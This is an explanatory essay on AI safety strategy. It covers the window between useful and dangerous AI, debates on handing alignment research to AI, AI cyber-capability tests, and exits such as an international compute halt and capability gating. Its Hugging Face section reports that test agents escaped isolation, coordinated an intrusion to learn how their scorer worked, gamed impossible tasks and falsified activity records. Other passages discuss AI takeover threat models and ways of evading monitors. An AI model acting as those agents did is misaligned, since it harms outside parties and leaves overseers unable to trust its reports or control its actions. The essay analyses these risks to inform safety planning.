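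A planner therefore needs to know the order in which AI will acquire different abilities, and whether developers can change that order. The abilities required also depend on the job. Carlsmith suggests that AI might be able to help rival states coordinate before it can do alignment research, so it might become useful for coordination before it becomes dangerous, even if it becomes useful for alignment research only afterward.

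*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives a reason to doubt that AI will become useful and dangerous in a clear order. AI systems are already very good at some tasks and poor at others, and many companies in many countries are deploying them at once. The author expects that by the time an AI system is an expert safety researcher, other AI agents will already be doing high-stakes work throughout the economy, so there would be no quiet period in which to put the researcher to work first. The essay recommends spending a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power on safety at all times, instead of waiting for a special period. This argument is about how widely people use AI, so it does not show that AI could take over. But wide use makes a takeover easier if it gives AI systems access to more of what they would need.

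### The safety tax

The danger threshold marks the point where trouble becomes possible, but not how hard it is to stay safe beyond it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who discussed the window with Carlsmith, describes this difficulty in terms of what he calls the safety tax, the extra investment a developer has to make in safety on top of what it spends on making AI capable. He expects the tax to rise and then fall as AI advances, peaking when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent.

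He thinks the tax for preventing existential catastrophe is low for the first AGI systems, because a system about as clever as a person has few ways to threaten everyone. It would struggle to build its own power base. It could hardly become a leading AI laboratory in secret, because that takes so much computing power. It might try to steer its developer from the inside, but a company watching for this could make it much harder.

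For strong superintelligence, he expects the tax to have fallen again. By then, researchers would have a mature theory of how to build safe systems and a lot of practice with less powerful ones. They could design systems whose thinking was safe by construction, unlike earlier systems, which had needed constant supervision.

During the period of high AI risk, AI would be powerful enough to threaten humanity, but the methods for making it safe would still be immature. Capability research could also gain its largest lead over safety research then. AI learns fastest on tasks where results can be scored automatically, and it is easier to score whether a model got better at mathematics than whether it became more trustworthy. Safety research may also depend on philosophical judgement that capability research does not need.

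Cotton-Barratt doesn't hold this view with great confidence, and its weakest part is the claim that the tax eventually falls. That claim assumes that AI will become good at judging questions with no clear right answer, and that somebody will have kept the earlier systems safe enough to learn from. If he is right about the peak, a developer leaving the window would soon face the tax at its highest. A planner should then use the window to prepare for that, including by arranging with other developers that all of them will accept the tax.

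### Whether AI can take over safety work without being able to take over the world

The most ambitious use of the window would be to hand all safety research over to AI. Joe Rogero of MIRI argues in *We won't get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel* (2025) that this cannot work. He was responding to a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt imagined AI systems that try hard to do what their developer wants and outperform the best human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other research that people do on computers.

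Rogero estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that AI systems capable of solving alignment could take over the world through their abilities alone, since they would also be fast and numerous. He is more than 90 percent confident that these systems would also be smart enough to wonder why they should solve alignment.

His reason is that the work would lead the AI to examine its own goals. Human instructions are full of conflicts and gaps, and an AI that stopped to ask about each one would never finish anything, so it would have to be good at weighing competing aims. It would also spend the equivalent of years thinking about what drives AI systems. Rogero thinks it would discover along the way that its goals are not quite humanity's.

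He doesn't expect weaker systems to do better. He quotes a colleague's prediction that a slightly superhuman AI asked to solve alignment would be stumped, refuse to help because helping was against its interests, be confidently wrong, or visibly get nowhere. Even if there were a suitable level of capability, he thinks the range would be too narrow for developers to hit with their present tools, and that the leading companies would go straight past it.

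In the comments, Greenblatt conceded that AI systems this capable would be a serious threat and would be difficult to control while doing useful work. He thought the systems could probably take over without becoming any more capable if people deployed them widely without strong countermeasures and let industry keep growing for several years. He also accepted that if people relied on such systems to run safety research, the systems would be able to take over "almost by definition", though he put a question mark after the phrase.

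Greenblatt disagreed that the systems would want to. Rogero had replied that if people could already build a powerful AI without misaligned goals, they wouldn't need it to solve alignment. Greenblatt thought this treated two tasks of very different difficulty as one. People may be unable to align a vastly superhuman AI themselves but able to align one that is only just good enough to take over the research. He thought it reasonably likely that systems at this level would not scheme against their developers even without a major advance, although he agreed that ensuring this would probably be hard.

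The two men also turned out to mean different things by alignment. Rogero meant that an AI is guided entirely by human values and would still be after thinking them through. Greenblatt meant only that an AI reliably pursues its developer's aims while people depend on it for safety research. Rogero thinks that unless alignment is nearly complete, it makes a more capable AI almost no safer, because any misalignment gives a smart system a reason to seize power.

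Another commenter, Buck Shlegeris, pointed out that people could plan to get useful work from misaligned AI systems even if those systems know that their goals differ from ours. Rogero answered that he suspected any AI able to solve alignment could also escape its developer's control, but he had put off arguing for this in detail.

Rogero estimates a 2 percent chance that AI companies will find and maintain the window, but his window requires an AI that can solve alignment and will fail to notice and act on its own misalignment. In Carlsmith's window, the AI may notice its misalignment, as long as it has no workable way to disempower humanity. Rogero's 2 percent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that W is positive.

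Judging from this exchange, there is probably no usable window for a complete handover. It would require very capable AI, and handing over the work also means giving up many of the checks that kept the danger threshold high. There may still be a window for partial help. Greenblatt hopes that weaker or closely supervised AI can do enough research to make the next systems trustworthy, so that the handover happens in the spicy zone but to AI that can be trusted with it.

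Whether that is enough depends on what kind of problem remains. Simon Lermen, who also commented, compared alignment to an excavation. A great deal of ordinary labour will clear the ground if it is all sand, but if there is bedrock underneath, AI of roughly human ability could shovel for years without getting through. He thought bedrock was more likely.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Several events in 2026 are evidence about how close current AI is to the danger threshold. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said that the break-in happened during tests of cybersecurity skills, with some of the usual safeguards reduced, and that an internal research model was mainly responsible.

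METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some agents risked ruining their own results by running experiments to get information for the group.

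The harm was real, and nobody had asked for it. Hundreds of agents also worked together here, so a planner can't assume that copies of a system will fail to organise. This matters because, in Carlsmith's account, humanity is more exposed when a takeover needs fewer AI systems to work together.

But the agents do not seem to have wanted power. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they were looking for another way to pass. Fortune (2026) had reported earlier that they wanted the answers to the test, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

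Their motive is only partly reassuring, because the danger threshold depends on what AI systems could do if they tried. A better reason to place these agents below the threshold is that the defence eventually worked. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was behind it. METR's analysis also indicates that the agents lost their access to Hugging Face on 13 July. A group of AI systems that one company can shut out within days is far from able to hold off governments.

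OpenAI's own defences did worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the behaviour behind the break-in had emerged more than two months earlier, and OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. METR notes that the compromise of OpenAI's systems continued after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the activity records it examined, which is a problem for AI monitoring that relies on such records.

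This supports Wentworth's complaint about the safety range. The k in D(k) has to stand for countermeasures as people operate them, which can be much weaker than the ones on paper. It also weakens Cotton-Barratt's case for a low safety tax on early AGI, since he counts on companies to watch for internal AI systems that pursue their own projects.

METR's investigation had limits. Three investigators, one of them Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the text. The agreed scope also excluded whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which matters more for the spicy zone than anything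 the investigators could answer.

### Tests of cyberattack skills

The break-in was one event, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cyber capabilities over several years. It estimates the longest tasks, measured in human expert time, that AI can complete at least 80 percent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that the estimated doubling time for this task length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. This raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

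AISI warns against reading too much into the trend. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models completed nearly all of those, so the tests can no longer measure the limits of the models' abilities. AISI adds that the results do not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how well it would perform against defended systems in the real world.

AISI has since built harder ranges, tests in which a model attacks a simulated computer network. The earlier range, which a model first completed in April, was a small network with weak defences. A new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur, in *OpenAI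 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the figures as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The failed forecast matters as much for planning as the result. If specialists can misjudge by this much how soon AI will pass a test they designed, estimates of the much vaguer danger threshold need a wide margin of error.

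Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Mathur reports that a setup error started them further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details. *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), a report by the Swiss radio station RFJ, adds that no human team was defending the network. But AISI kept the models off the internet throughout, and it regards the results as a lower bound on what they can do.

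Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes similar limits in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also says the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

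The results are therefore strong evidence that AI will be able to do serious damage to poorly defended organisations. They are weaker evidence that AI could disempower humanity, because breaking into computers would be only one step. The AI would also have to keep running while people tried to shut it down, and gain enough control over money, machines or people to win. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports fast gains in self-replication, the ability of an AI system to make working copies of itself. A system that can spread to new computers is harder to switch off, but its copies would still need computing power that somebody else owns and could cut off.

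Cyber skill also affects both terms in W = D(k) − U. The models that broke through Zero Energy could presumably help defenders too, which would bring the capability needed to harden the world's computers within reach. But the danger threshold would rise only after defenders had made the repairs.

AISI plans to start future versions of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network, and it is adding active defences to its tests. These changes should show more clearly how AI fares against a single organisation that actively defends itself. None of these tests measures whether AI could withstand the response of many organisations and governments at once, which it would have to do to disempower humanity.

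## Exits that do not use dangerous AI

Planners cannot yet use tests to determine how close AI is to the danger threshold, so an exit that stays well below it would be very attractive. People have proposed four: an international halt to AI development, smarter human researchers, AI systems with deliberate limits, and defences built with existing AI. A planner has to ask how long each would take and what would happen if somebody built a dangerous AI in the meantime.

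### How an international halt would work

MIRI's governance researchers want states to build an "off switch" for AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define this as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. States could build it without committing to use it, and Barnett and Scher think even people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want the option, because the same infrastructure would help against terrorism and conflict between states.

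Once states pressed the switch, the halt could go through three stages. If an emergency had set it off, such as an AI escaping from its developer, states would first have to deal with that. A pause of months or years would then give them time to agree on something more durable, and a moratorium lasting years or longer would follow.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out how states would enforce this.

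1. The United States and China lead a coalition and bring in other states, offering them security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions against those that refuse.
2. Intelligence and police agencies find the AI chips that already exist, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
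3. Inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility.
4. Nobody may train a model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
5. States ban research that would make general AI more capable or would weaken the monitoring. Narrow systems such as self-driving cars remain legal.
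6. If a project breaks the rules, states begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and can go on to disrupt the project by other means.

Under the agreement, people could keep using today's AI, but the limit on new training would be strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the agreement would allow.

The research ban, the most unusual part, is included because better methods reduce the computation needed for training. Much of this progress is gradual, but some comes in leaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another leap like that could make the training limit too high before inspectors noticed.

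Scher and colleagues admit that under the agreement the world would lose some benefits of better AI, inspectors might learn state secrets, and governments could misuse the systems for monitoring chips and researchers. The agreement would also leave the chips in existence, so a state that abandoned it could quickly start a large training run. If states destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a state that left the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but nobody could run today's AI on a large scale either.

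### Whether states could verify a halt today

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now. The evidence supports this for chips that inspectors know about, but much less for hidden chips.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined whether each part of enforcement would still work as the computing power needed to break the rules decreased. They considered only whether the methods are technically possible, not whether states would accept them.

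They think inspectors can control the chips inside monitored facilities. Inspectors would work on site, watch the machines with tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that it gives the same results. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. Cutting the power doesn't require new technology, but it would also interrupt legitimate work.

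Less intrusive methods are not ready. In the full version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues say that research on verification is at an early stage and that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass monitoring. They also say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden work. This difference is a reason to halt early, before anyone has trained an AI that is dangerous to run.

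New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say that only three companies make the special memory these chips need, and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. They think nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips.

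Finding existing chips is harder. Epoch AI has used public records and satellite images to identify the buildings that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, and governments with legal powers and spies could find many more of the chips. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners, and nearly 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners.

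Satellites can reliably find a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but they may miss smaller ones. The agreement's limit is 16 H100s, so a data centre could far exceed it without being detected. To see how much this matters, suppose each chip performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second in practice.

| Hidden chips | Time to reach the 10^24 limit | Time to reach 10^26 |
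|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 8 months |

A hidden site with 1,000 chips could therefore break the agreement within a month. It might not produce anything dangerous, since Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, and companies have already trained models well above it. The site with 10,000 chips is more worrying. A violator might also split the work between many small sites. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent research describes simulations by Robi Rahman in which a developer exceeds 10^26 operations with less than $4 billion of hardware, none of it in groups large enough to trigger monitoring. A government could afford that, though it would have trouble buying so many chips unnoticed once inspectors were tracking new ones.

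The results of these calculations get worse if training methods keep improving. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a training job that takes 10,000 chips now would fit on 16 in just under six years. An analysis MIRI published in December 2025 suggests that the computation needed to match what somebody else has already achieved might fall sixtyfold a year. At that rate, the same job would fit on 16 chips in about 19 months. Even the slower rate would ruin a halt meant to last decades, so such a halt depends on the research ban.

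*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), also by Scher, lists nearly thirty ways to check that researchers are obeying such a ban. Some are familiar from arms control, such as whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. Others include having AI review a company's code and testing its models for unexplained gains in ability. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so states could keep track of most of them. But a handful of people could work out a better method in private, and they would probably be caught only when they needed many chips to test it.

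Very few people have worked on any of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that, as of early 2025, most technical problems specific to verification were receiving little or no work. The exceptions it lists are $4.1 million granted in 2024 for one kind of hardware safeguard and a further $2 million to $10 million expected later. Research has since advanced, and MIRI's 2026 papers include a way to detect training from a chip's power and memory use without reading its data, and a way to record what enters and leaves a data centre without revealing the contents to inspectors.

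States could probably enforce a crude halt now if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres and were willing to turn chips off when in doubt. They can't yet enforce one that rival states would find easy to tolerate.

### Yudkowsky's objection, and why MIRI came to favour a halt

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that humanity cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because chips and better methods keep spreading. If all the leading developers held back, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

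MIRI's proposal is an attempt to meet that condition. Its research ban is meant to stop progress in software. Hardware would still progress because factories would go on making chips, but the chips would have to be kept where inspectors can monitor them. Whether this is close enough to a complete stop depends on how well the inspectors do their job.

MIRI made the halt its main goal in 2023, having previously put much more hope in using aligned AI to stop others from building dangerous AI. Its leaders said they changed course because they had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because they had found politicians and the public more receptive than they expected after ChatGPT appeared. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan they knew of looked worse. So MIRI did not decide that the 2022 objection was wrong. A halt that only delays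 the danger is still very valuable to people who think the alternative is extinction, especially if somebody can use the delay to solve the problem.

Governments are far from agreeing to one. The United States and China discussed a way to warn each other of serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met and agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement, and that Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

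The United States mostly lacks even the domestic part of an off switch. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of legal powers to halt AI systems, found none in the 2026 presidential order on AI or in the White House accord that AI companies signed the same year. But *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026) reports that a bill requiring location verification for AI chips passed a House of Representatives committee almost unanimously. And in June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) urged readers to take that statement to their politicians.

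A halt also has to end somehow, and Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. Scher and colleagues would lift it once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. If that takes too long, they warn, leaders may fear a secret project so much that they consider ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Those leaders would then be rushing to build dangerous AI after years in which nobody had practised building it.

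### Smarter human researchers

One way to use a halt is to produce people who are better at alignment research than anyone alive today. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think people at today's level of ability shouldn't attempt to align superintelligence. They would rather make some people more intelligent and leave the problem to those people. Soares also thinks officials would struggle to judge whether an AI is safe enough to build, but could much more easily tell whether an attempt to enhance human intelligence has worked.

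The method closest to use is embryo selection. A couple going through IVF produces several embryos, a laboratory estimates from each one's genes how the child would score on intelligence tests, and the couple picks the highest. The average gain is roughly

gain = i × 15 × √(R²/2)

where 15 is the spread of IQ scores in the population (one standard deviation), R² is the share of the variation in scores that the genetic test predicts, and i depends on the number of embryos. The division by two is there because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do.

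For ten embryos, i is about 1.54. If the test predicted 10 percent of the variation, choosing the best of ten would add about 5 points. Choosing from a hundred embryos would raise i only to about 2.5 and the gain to about 8 points. The real gain may be smaller, because genetic tests tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between families.

A gain of 5 IQ points is small for one child, but if the average of a large group rose from 100 to 105, nearly three times as many people would score above 145. Even so, people with such scores already exist, and it is not clear that having more of them would solve a problem that today's researchers have been unable to solve. Selecting over several generations, or editing many genes at once, might have a much larger effect, but neither is an established way of having children.

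The halt would also have to last until the children grow up, and somebody conceived today might start doing original research in about 25 years. If training methods improved threefold every year during that time, the computation needed for a dangerous AI would fall by a factor of more than 800 billion. If the research ban held the improvement to 10 percent a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 11.

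Brain emulation could avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody knows how to do it. Researchers would have to scan a preserved brain in enough detail to trace its connections, work out how each kind of cell behaves, run the result as a computer program and check that it thinks like the original person. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, including how strongly each connection affects the next cell and how that strength changes as the brain learns.

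An emulated researcher would be extremely useful because people could make thousands of copies and run them faster than a living brain. But some of the same abilities make AI dangerous. A thousand fast copies of one person could find and exploit weaknesses in the world's computers, and a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy after years of isolation or after someone altered the program. Emulation would therefore probably cross the danger threshold too. Its advantage is that it starts with a human mind, whose motives people understand much better than those of a trained AI.

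The research could bring dangerous AI back in other ways. Detailed knowledge of how the brain learns might show engineers how to build AI with much less computation, so a research ban would also have to cover some neuroscience. Scientists in a hurry would want help from the best available AI, which would give states a respectable reason to relax the training limit. States that expect a short halt should fund the research before the halt begins, because building the field from nothing would take up much of the available time.

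Enhanced researchers would still have to align a superintelligence eventually, or persuade the world never to build one. Like today's developers, they would face a first critical attempt, but they would understand the problem better and have no rival close behind.

### AI systems with deliberate limits

Developers could instead build AI that is powerful in some ways but lacks what it would need to take over. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that people could have very capable AI without building a single general agent. They would use a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Existing services would help people develop new ones as needed. Together the services could do almost anything, but none would pursue long-term goals of its own.

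To use services like these for an exit, people would divide the work into small tasks. For computer security, one service might search a program for flaws, another might write repairs and a third might test them. People would decide which repairs to install. None of the services would need information about the others.

The collection might still be able to overpower humanity, so this design's safety depends on keeping its parts separate. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that this could be difficult, because OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents communicated anyway. But it was not a fair test of Drexler's design, because those agents ran on general models and worked on long tasks, both of which he wanted people to avoid.

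The 2026 Singapore Consensus treats AI as hardest to control when a system is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein shapes, is extremely good at that one task but takes no action by itself. A future self-driving car might need no supervision and drive better than any human, but it could not plan a takeover because it would only be able to drive. Developers might therefore keep AI safe by limiting any one of these three qualities.

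Limits on autonomy are the easiest to remove. A system that only gives advice becomes an agent once somebody writes a short program that carries out the advice and prompts the system for the next step. People have a strong incentive to do this, because checking every step is slow and expensive. The Singapore Consensus reports that companies released many more AI agents in 2025, with greater autonomy, and that the open-source agent OpenClaw and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

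Limits on generality can work if developers build them in from the start. The Consensus describes an experiment in which researchers left texts about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model was then more than ten times as hard to retrain in that subject as models given the usual safeguards after training. Removing knowledge from a finished model has worked less well, and someone with the weights can often restore the knowledge with a few hundred steps of further training.

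This is useful against bioweapons, because a programmer rarely needs an AI that can explain how to grow a virus. It helps much less with alignment research. An AI used to look for deception in other AI systems needs knowledge of how deception works, and one used to test whether a monitor can be fooled must be able to generate ways to fool it.

Limiting the intelligence of AI systems does little harm to most everyday work, such as summarising documents or answering simple questions, because a modest model is good enough. The limits are a much bigger problem in scientific research and military planning, where a slightly better system can be very valuable. They are also a problem for alignment research, where people want to use AI because they find the work too hard or too slow to do themselves.

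Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without pursuing goals of its own. It could guard a more dangerous system by estimating how likely each proposed action was to break a safety rule and blocking the risky ones. But it would have to understand the other system's plans well enough to foresee their effects, so it couldn't be much less intelligent than that system. An owner could turn it into an agent by asking which of a thousand actions would be most likely to achieve some goal, then taking that action. Its safety would depend on how people used it, so it would not be passively safe.

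Limited AI is a good way to get benefits from AI at lower risk, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building a system without limits. Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about weak AI in general. The limits would last longer if governments imposed them on everyone. MIRI's draft agreement would do roughly that by allowing narrow AI and forbidding more general training. Narrow AI might also help the agreement survive, because people getting better medicines and safer cars would have less to gain from breaking it.

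### Defences built with present AI

The remaining option is to leave AI development alone and make the world harder to attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called this approach d/acc in a 2023 essay. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, though he also uses it for decentralisation and democracy. He wants people to speed up secure software, indoor air cleaning, early warning of epidemics and other technologies that protect everyone without giving a central authority more power.

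AI can already do much of the work of fixing flaws in software. The process has five steps: find a flaw, write a repair, test it, distribute it and get every user to install it. AI has greatly sped up finding flaws. The Singapore Consensus reports that new models raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. AI can also help to write and test repairs. But getting every user to install them depends on people. Hospitals run old machines that they can't easily switch off, and many household devices never receive updates.

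Protection against pandemics depends even less on AI. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and laboratories can look for new diseases in sewage. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can remove germs from indoor air. These measures mostly need money, rules and builders, and installing them widely would take years.

MIRI's researchers doubt that defences can be enough. Barnett and Scher think some technologies, including biological weapons, are much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Scher and colleagues call it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They say superintelligence might enable advanced nanotechnology and new methods of psychological manipulation, for example.

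This is a serious objection, because an attacker needs only one weakness and the defenders have to cover them all. But some defences don't depend on predicting the attack. An air filter works against viruses that nobody has designed yet, and a country with food reserves and machinery that can run without the internet is harder to bring down by almost any means. Against AI not much stronger than today's, defences only have to prevent the AI from permanently disempowering humanity, not prevent every disaster. The objection is strongest against superintelligence, because no one can say what defence would be good enough.

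Defensive technology is therefore more likely to raise the danger threshold than to end the acute risk period. If AI keeps improving, defenders have to keep up with it indefinitely. Buterin seems to accept that they might need more time. In January 2025 he suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

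Researchers at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, propose speeding up uses of AI that would help humanity manage the danger. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, covers defences against specific threats, but also tools that help people judge what is true and tools that help them negotiate and keep agreements. Developers could make these tools available sooner by collecting the right data, building easy-to-use products and setting aside computing power for them.

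Some of these tools could work with existing models, and tools for checking agreements would directly help a halt. But almost every tool improves when its developer uses a stronger general model. If a treaty-checking tool makes too many mistakes, its developers will want the next model, and so will everyone who is counting on the treaty. A plan based on present AI can slowly come to depend on whatever AI comes out next. To prevent this, a planner would have to decide beforehand which models are acceptable and accept the loss if they turn out not to be good enough.

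### Comparing the routes

These routes are more plausible in combination. A halt alone offers no safe way to end it, but it would give enhanced researchers time in which they might find one. Limited AI could make the halt easier to tolerate, and better defences would reduce the damage if somebody cheated. The combination depends on states agreeing to the halt and maintaining it for decades. Defensive technology is the only part that can make much progress without that agreement.

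| Route | Most dangerous capability it needs | Time | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Nothing beyond existing AI | Possibly decades | States refuse to join, or a hidden project succeeds as training gets cheaper |
| Smarter people through embryo selection | None | At least 25 years | The halt ends first, or the gains are too small |
| Brain emulation | Digital minds that people can copy and speed up | Unknown, probably decades | The halt ends first, or the research helps someone build dangerous AI |
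| Limited AI | Expert skill in narrow fields, some of it open to misuse | Partly available now | Users remove the limits, or other developers never adopt them |
| Defensive technology | Finding security flaws, which also helps attackers | Months for some software, years for buildings and equipment | Stronger AI finds an attack that nobody can stop |

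## Raising capability in gated steps

A worldwide halt looks unlikely soon, and even a halt would have to end one day, so developers need a way to decide when a more capable system is safe enough to build. Under capability gating, a developer raises AI capability, or access to it, in limited steps, and takes each step only after meeting safety conditions it stated beforehand. This can keep the developer from crossing the danger threshold by accident. If there is a usable window, it also gives the developer a chance to stop there.

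### The procedure

Take the developer from the earlier example, who wants AI to repair the world's insecure software. It might proceed as follows.

1. It chooses the size of the next step. It plans a training run that should make the model somewhat better at repairing software, and estimates how far the result could exceed its expectations.
2. It writes down which capabilities will trigger which safeguards. It might decide that if the model can break into a well-defended network without help, only vetted staff may use it, and only in a sealed facility.
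3. It tests the model during training as well as afterwards, using checkpoints, which are copies saved along the way.
4. It limits internal use. A few employees give the model low-stakes work under close monitoring before anyone lets it work on the company's own systems.
5. It widens access by purpose. People who maintain software for hospitals and power grids might get the full repair ability months before ordinary customers do.
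6. It stops if a condition fails. It goes back to the last model that passed, and continues only after fixing the problem and repeating the tests.

The developer needs to write the conditions early because, by the time the test results arrive, it will have paid for the training run, and customers and investors will be waiting. If it decides only then which results are acceptable, it will be tempted to accept the ones it got.

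The conditions also have to be specific. A promise to "take appropriate precautions if the model becomes dangerous" doesn't commit anyone to a particular action. A usable condition specifies the test, the result that counts as a failure, the safeguard that must follow and the person who can stop the work.

### How large a step to take

Each step should be small enough that the new model stays below the danger threshold even if training adds more ability than expected. Suppose, on the invented scale used earlier, that the threshold is at 130 points and the developer's best model scores 95. The tests may have missed 5 points of ability. The developer expects the next run to add 12 points, but it could add 8 more. At worst, the new model reaches 120 points, 10 below the threshold. With the same margins of error, a run expected to add 25 points could produce a model at 133, which is over the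 threshold.

The smaller run is safe only if the estimate of the danger threshold is right. If the true threshold could be 10 points lower than estimated, the run has no safety margin, and the developer should take a smaller step or improve its countermeasures first.

Small steps limit how bad a surprise can be, but they leave less time for testing each model. Suppose a developer wants to raise its models' capability score by 30 points and has 60 days for all testing. Ten steps of 3 points would allow six days of testing per model, while two steps of 15 points would allow thirty. Six days may be enough to repeat a standard set of tests, but not to investigate strange behaviour.

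A developer can combine the two by running quick tests at every small step and a full examination once the total change is large enough. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 worked roughly like this, calling for new tests whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had risen fourfold, and at least every three months. The developer has to measure the total change from the last model that had a full examination. If it compares each model only with the one just before it, it could take ten steps, find no important change at any of them, and end up with a very different system.

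### What should trigger a safeguard

Developers and governments can set thresholds on the computing power used in training, on measured capability or on estimated risk.

| Threshold on | When the developer knows the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Only loosely related to what the model can do |
| Measured capability | During or after training | The model already exists, and tests can miss abilities |
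| Estimated risk | After weighing capability, safeguards and surroundings | Depends heavily on the judgement of whoever makes the estimate |

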